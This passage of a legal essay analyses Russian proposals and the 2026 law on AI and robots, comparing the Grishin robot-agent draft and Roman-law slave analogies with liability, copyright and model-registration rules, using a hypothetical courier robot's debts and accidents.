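She also credits the draft to Grishin himself and presents it as a response to the European Parliament's resolution on robotics, which came two months after the draft, in February 2017. The mistake affects her account of the debate, because she writes that Russian scholars saw robots only as objects before the resolution, when Iriskina and Belyakov had already written otherwise.

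Filipova and Koroteev would classify AI systems by function. Most would remain objects, but some would be "electronic agents" with the status of quasi-subjects. These could include a robot-agent, but also software without a body, which the draft excluded.

Calling the robot a quasi-subject would do little to settle whether it could be liable for its debt to the warehouse. Channov holds that it could be, Chubukova holds that it could not, and Golovina's definition leaves the question open.

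### The Roman slave

Rybin (2025) looks for a legal system that worked out such rules in detail. In *Правосубъектность искусственного интеллекта в свете концепций римского права* ("The legal personality of artificial intelligence in the light of the concepts of Roman law"), he takes up the jurist Durdenevsky's 1918 idea of a "reduced subject", a category that included children, animals and Roman slaves. Rybin thinks the slave is the best model for AI.

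Roman law treated slaves as things, but masters wanted to use their abilities in business. A master could set aside assets, called a *peculium*, for a slave to manage. Slaves made contracts while running estates and captaining merchant ships. A slave's own debts were "natural obligations," which meant that a creditor could not sue the slave but could keep any payment received. The creditor could instead sue the master, whose liability was limited to the value of the *peculium*.

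The draft's Article 127.3 limits the owner's ordinary liability in nearly the same way. The Roman model might also settle who owns the robot's fund, which the draft leaves unclear. The *peculium* came out of the master's property and the slave only managed it, but it still limited what creditors could recover. Under this model, the courier firm would own the 300,000 roubles, and the warehouse would sue the firm for that amount.

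Gribanov and Belkanov (2024), two legal theorists in Yekaterinburg, draw a very different rule from the same history in *De servitus nova*. They start with trading programs such as the one at Knight Capital, an American firm that lost more than 460 million dollars in 2012 after its system turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders within 45 minutes. Gribanov and Belkanov think such programs have legal capacity, because they perform legal acts without a direct command, but are not subjects of law, because they depend on algorithms that people set. On their reading, Roman law separated legal capacity from being a subject of law, whereas modern lawyers assume that the two go together.

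They derive five principles from the jurist Gaius. The AI acts in the name and interests of its operator unless a court rules otherwise, for instance after a technical error. All rights and duties arising from its acts belong to the operator. If the operator is not the owner, the AI may do only what the owner has expressly allowed, and the owner bears the risk if the software lacks the necessary restrictions. The AI may act for third parties only on the operator's direct instruction, and the operator is liable. It may acquire property only for the operator or someone the operator names.

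These principles leave out the *peculium*, so the courier firm, as operator, would owe the warehouse all 500,000 roubles, not 300,000. The principles also reverse the draft's starting point, under which a robot-agent without recorded authority acts in its own name. This approach is simpler and safer for creditors, but it is hard to see what the program's "legal capacity" consists of, since the program never has a right or duty of its own. Gribanov and Belkanov place the Grishin draft among proposals for full legal personality, and wrongly state that it reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in 2016.

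Rybin is less certain about who should take the master's place. He prefers the manufacturer, who controls the technology more than its users do and can more easily prevent harm. However, "manufacturer" may cover programmers, data suppliers and many others, and he wants liability to depend on what each knew or should have known. That would protect victims less than a clear rule would. Choosing the manufacturer also fits the Roman model badly, because the master who answered for a slave's contracts was the one who profited from them. In the courier example, the firm is the one that profits.

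Rybin also reports that the legal scholar Klaus Heine objects to the comparison because slaves were real people who could think and feel, and could do far more than an AI system does on its own. Rybin answers that a lack of emotion does not rule out similar thinking, and that some AI systems far exceed ordinary human skills.

Others object that the law must not treat a rational being as a thing. Rybin replies that equal treatment would lead to something like the medieval trials of animals, in which defence counsel argued that the animals had not been properly summoned. This comparison shows that a trial of an AI system could be absurd, but not that the law may treat a rational being as property.

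Gribanov and Belkanov answer the ethical objection more directly. They say that AI programs have neither full human intelligence nor feelings of their own, and give the example of a chess program that cannot solve an elementary chemistry problem. General-purpose models have since made that example out of date, so their answer now depends mainly on the absence of feelings. If that absence became doubtful, the slave would be a much worse precedent than the company, because owning a company does not wrong it.

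## What Russian policy took from the proposals

Russia has adopted neither the robot-agent nor the special article on robots as property. Its policy has roughly followed the order that Arkhipov and Naumov recommended, from a strategy to a general statute and then to detailed decrees. But the statute, Russia's first on AI, covers only large AI models and mainly supports the companies that build them. The ordinary rules of the Civil Code still govern a robot's debts and any harm the robot causes.

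### A plan in four steps

Arkhipov and Naumov end their 2017 paper with a plan for legislation. The state would first settle its priorities and adopt a concept for developing Russian robotics, including a part on law. Parliament would then pass a basic law, for example "On Robotics in the Russian Federation". This law would classify robots, set out the rights and duties of manufacturers, sellers, holders and users, regulate the registration of models, and define when a robot is a source of increased danger. Parliament would next amend the civil, criminal and administrative codes, as well as laws on matters such as consumer protection, road safety and health care. Finally, ministries would adjust their own regulations.

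The Grishin draft did not follow the order of this plan, because it amended the Civil Code before there was a concept or a basic law, which explains some of its gaps. The authors' summary of the bill lists provisions missing from the printed text, such as separate categories for household, medical and transport robots, and rules on access to a robot's information system. They were already working on the separate statute, so the summary probably describes both documents.

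They argued that liability for robots would become a pressing problem once autonomous machines spread beyond specialised settings such as factories, and that it would be too late to regulate by the time the problem affected large numbers of people.

In September 2017 Arkhipov and Naumov's firm signed a co-operation agreement with Robopravo, a research centre that drafted legal acts on robotics and studied foreign law. Four days later Robopravo was due to discuss a strategy of state support for robotics with the industry's national association, which would have begun the plan's first step. The centre, then headed by Andrey Neznamov, published its Model Convention the same year. The firm's press release on the agreement (Dentons, 2017) mentions the Grishin draft but no convention. The agreement is evidence of a working relationship, but it does not establish that Arkhipov or Naumov wrote any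 of the convention.

The state first acted in October 2019, when President Putin approved a national AI strategy up to 2030. The stated aims of the decree, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019) ("On the development of artificial intelligence in the Russian Federation"), are faster development, more research and better access to information and computing power. Putin revised the strategy in 2024. In August 2020 the Government approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics until 2024, *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), and addressed it to the federal ministries and the space corporation Roscosmos.

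A strategy followed by a concept on law fits the plan, but this is weak evidence of influence because governments often prepare legislation this way. Shared authorship would be better evidence. Naumov was one of four people who led *Правовые аспекты использования искусственного интеллекта* (2021) ("Legal aspects of the use of artificial intelligence"), a report by the Higher School of Economics in Moscow on research it carried out in 2020. He was still working on AI law that year, when the concept appeared, but this does not show that he helped draft it.

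Neznamov, a lawyer from the early robot-law debate, later moved to Sberbank, a state bank and major AI developer that builds its own models. In *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia*, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), who all work at the bank, discuss how the country regulates AI. His move does not, however, connect the Grishin draft to any later official text.

The subject of the policy also changed. Arkhipov and Naumov's proposals dealt with robotics, the 2019 strategy with AI, and the 2020 concept with both. A statute came only in 2026, and it didn't cover robots or most AI.

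### How the 2026 law lost its liability rules

The first text of the bill appeared on 18 March 2026, according to *Закон об ИИ в России* ("The AI law in Russia", 2026) by the law firm BGP Litigation. The bill's title referred to the "fundamentals of state regulation" of AI, and the bill covered the development, introduction and use of AI systems in general.

On 23 April the Presidential Council on civil legislation, which reviews bills that affect the Civil Code, declined to support the AI regulation bill. In June the government circulated a much shorter version. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that it had 13 articles instead of 21 and a new title, "On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies".

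The State Duma passed this version on 8 July, and the upper house approved it on 17 July. Kuznetsov (2026) reported for the state broadcaster Vesti on 26 July that Putin had signed it. The main provisions of the new law, No. 243-FZ, have been in force since 1 September, according to Bobrov's (2026) article *Закон для нейросети* ("A law for the neural network") in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*.

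Sukhanov's criticism of fault-based liability concerns the March text. He first presented the criticism at a conference on 17 April and published it in June, describing the bill as one the government had recently introduced in the Duma. This seems to be a mistake, because on 22 June www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the government was still expected to submit the bill, by then shortened, later that week. The liability article he criticises is not in the law, so his objections to it do not apply to the rules now in force.

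The Council objected that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. These objections may help to explain why the article disappeared. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the firm where Vladislav Arkhipov now works, presents the cuts as a result of the Council's criticism.

Businesses had also complained to the government that the bill would raise costs, delay products and drive development abroad, according to Meduza, and experts objected most to the demand that favoured models use Russian data and Russian developers. These complaints explain why the government relaxed the rules on such models, but not why it dropped the liability article. The Council's criticism is a more likely cause, since the article would have been more lenient on developers than the Code is, and they had little reason to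 fight it.

The law that remains is a framework. The Duma reports in *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) ("Law on the development of AI technologies in Russia adopted") that its chairman, Vyacheslav Volodin, said the Government would now write the decrees needed to apply the law and deputies would have to return to its main provisions before the end of the year. By October the digital ministry was preparing six decrees.

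At this point the state departed from the four-step plan. Arkhipov and Naumov had proposed a package of amendments to the codes after the basic law and before the decrees. According to Sukhanov, the explanatory note to the March bill stated that existing statutes needed no changes, and the government went straight from the framework law to decrees.

Supporters of this approach worry, as Arkhipov and Naumov did, that technology changes faster than law. Valentin Malykh, who heads language-model development at MWS AI, part of the telecoms group MTS, told Bobrov that leading models now appear every week, while a bill took about half a year to pass through the last Duma. Arkhipov and Naumov concluded that lawyers should start early, whereas the Duma concluded in 2026 that the statute should contain little detail because a decree is easier to update.

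Leaving rules to subordinate acts makes sense for technical requirements, but less so for liability, which www1.ru lists among the matters left to them. Under Article 3 of the Civil Code, the Code prevails over any government decree that contradicts it. Decrees could fill in details, but changing who pays would need another statute.

### Still an object

Sukhanov found almost nothing to praise in the March bill except that it did not make AI a subject of law. But he thought its Article 13, which would have protected intellectual property "created by an automated system", could be an indirect way of giving AI rights of its own.

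His own account of the article, however, suggests that the AI would have owned nothing. The article required the owner of an AI service to agree with the model's developer on how rights to the output would pass, and to specify ownership of the material in its contracts with users. All the parties to these contracts are people and companies. The provision was still hard to reconcile with the Code, under which an author must be a human being. Denuo reports that the final law has no rules on copyright in works created by AI.

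The law defines a large model as a computer program that has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), serves as a basis for other software and suits many different tasks. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) quotes a further element, that the program pursues "objectives defined by a person". The Grishin draft had defined a robot by its ability to determine its own actions without full human control. The 2026 definition emphasises the human role instead, although one system could easily satisfy both definitions.

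All the duties in the law fall on existing legal subjects, and nothing in it corresponds to the robot-agent. A developer, for instance, can only be a company or a registered sole trader. An earlier version also included private individuals, according to LINUX.ORG.RU's *Что изменит новый российский закон об ИИ* (2026) ("What the new Russian AI law will change"), a guide for hobbyists.

The law gives robots no entitlements, and its supporting decrees concern models and their developers, but some coverage suggested that it went further. In *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) joked that a neural network was no longer a "trembling creature" but now "has the right", a play on a line from Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. They also wrote that later rules would settle what robots are entitled to.

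The law's scope is nearly the reverse of the Grishin draft's, which excluded software without a device. The law covers large programs regardless of the device they run on. Denuo notes that it does not cover computer vision and narrow applied algorithms. A delivery robot that steers with such software would be a central case under the draft but fall outside the law. If the robot also used a large language model to talk to customers, the law would cover the model but not the robot itself.

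The result is close to the draft's default position that robots are property. But the government need not have taken this from Article 138, because machines and programs were already objects under the Code.

### Who would pay

Article 11 of the March bill would have made AI model developers, system operators and service owners liable for a harmful result only if they knew, or should have known, that it could occur. They would not have been liable if they had obeyed the law and taken exhaustive measures to prevent the result, and if nobody exercising reasonable care could have discovered the defect. If several were at fault, each would have paid in proportion to their fault.

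Suppose that, in the courier example, a court found the firm 60 per cent at fault for the pedestrian's injuries and the software developer 40 per cent. Under Article 11, the firm would owe 420,000 of the 700,000 roubles and the developer 280,000. If the developer were bankrupt, the pedestrian would not receive the 280,000. Sukhanov objects that Article 1080 of the Code makes people who cause harm together jointly liable, so the victim can demand the whole sum from either of them.

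The difference is greater if nobody was at fault, for example because no reasonable inspection would have found the software error. Article 11 would then have left the pedestrian with nothing. Under the Grishin draft, the holder of a dangerous robot could not avoid paying by showing that it had taken care. But Article 11 also provided that liability would follow existing legislation, which includes the strict rule on sources of increased danger. Sukhanov calls this a contradiction, and a court might have used it to award the pedestrian the full amount.

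He proposes instead to apply that strict rule to AI and to count operators, service owners and, under certain conditions, developers among the holders who must pay. This would protect the pedestrian better than the draft, which let the courier firm pass the whole claim to a developer that had caused the accident. With joint liability, the pedestrian could pursue both the firm and the developer.

Sukhanov applies the rule very broadly, though. He cites the March bill's requirement that everyone consider risks to life, health and property, but a duty to consider risks does not show that every use is unusually dangerous. Denis Astafyev, a financial-technology entrepreneur whom Bobrov interviewed, observes that the same model may write greetings or help a doctor analyse medical data, and that mistakes in the two tasks have very different consequences. The draft's test was better on this point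 because the result depended on the particular robot.

Sukhanov is more convincing about contracts. He writes that a carrier that replaces its drivers with AI remains a carrier, and Article 796 of the Code still presumes that it is to blame for lost or damaged cargo. If the courier firm's robot loses a parcel, the customer can claim against the firm as before. Similarly, the robot cannot be a party to the storage contract, so a warehouse that dealt with the firm through its robot could claim the whole storage bill of 500,000 roubles from the firm.

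The July law did not adopt Article 11 or Sukhanov's alternative. The fault-based rule has gone, but no statute confirms that AI is a source of increased danger. A court would have to decide whether the delivery robot is one under the existing Article 1079, without the test for robots that the draft would have added.

Roman Mezentsev, an independent expert on banking technology, told Kulikov and Kapranov that the rules should specify who pays when a model makes something up and causes a loss: the user, the company that deployed it or the developer. Astafyev thinks it would be wrong to blame the developer automatically, since an error can also arise when another company adapts the model or when a user acts on its output. The draft partly met this objection because it required the owner or holder to first prove that the developer was responsible.

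### A register with another purpose

The July law looks most like the draft in its provisions on registration. It creates two kinds of officially recognised model. A "sovereign" model comes entirely from a Russian developer, which must be able to reproduce the whole process of building it. A "national" model may contain foreign components if they have an open-source licence. The Government will decide how to register both. As in the draft, the developer chooses whether to apply, and the register covers models rather than individual copies or machines.

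Registration in the draft made legal capacity possible, whereas the new status gives the developer access to state support and some government data. It also lets the developer train the model on protected works that are lawfully available, apparently without paying for them. In return, the developer must keep the model secure, set rules for its use and maintain technical documentation. Russian owners must control the company, and the data centres must be in Russia and belong to Russian companies. The state will also check whether the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

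A warehouse would, in effect, learn from the new register who controls the model and where the data is kept. Like the draft's register, the new one would not show whether there was any money to pay the warehouse's bill.

States have long approved types of car and aircraft before individual machines enter service. Policymakers could have taken the idea of registering models from that practice, so the resemblance to the Grishin draft does not amount to borrowing.

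Registration may also become less voluntary. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, explain that the Government may name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. They expect state information systems to come first but warn that the list could grow. The rules on the two statuses start on 1 March 2027. Some systems already in use will be exempt from these restrictions until September 2032 if they keep and process their data in Russia. The robot-law draft also let the Government decide where robot-agents could operate, but it would not have required anyone to use one.

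According to LINUX.ORG.RU, private use of a model requires no registration, and foreign models with neither "sovereign" nor "national" status remain legal. Meduza cites a source of the business outlet RBC who thought that Sberbank's model qualified as sovereign and the internet company Yandex's model as national. If so, the first beneficiaries will be two of the country's largest technology developers rather than robot makers.

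A separate expert draft, "On the Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems", published in October 2026, goes further. It proposes rules on liability for AI errors and would create a register of trusted AI systems, although the government had dropped the idea of "trusted" models in June. Sergey Karpovich, of the technology group T1, told Bobrov that compulsory approval of every update to a model would take a lot of work and still not rule out mistakes.

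His warning also applies to part of the Grishin draft, which did not clearly distinguish between altering a registered model and merely changing a robot's parameters. Frequent software updates would have made that distinction important.

The October text would also let people refuse to deal with a neural network in certain cases and require a human to review important decisions. Mezentsev had asked for something similar in July, so that a bank customer could have an employee reconsider a credit score calculated by AI. The robot-agent's emergency function was a similar safeguard, but the customer had to pay if he used it without good reason.
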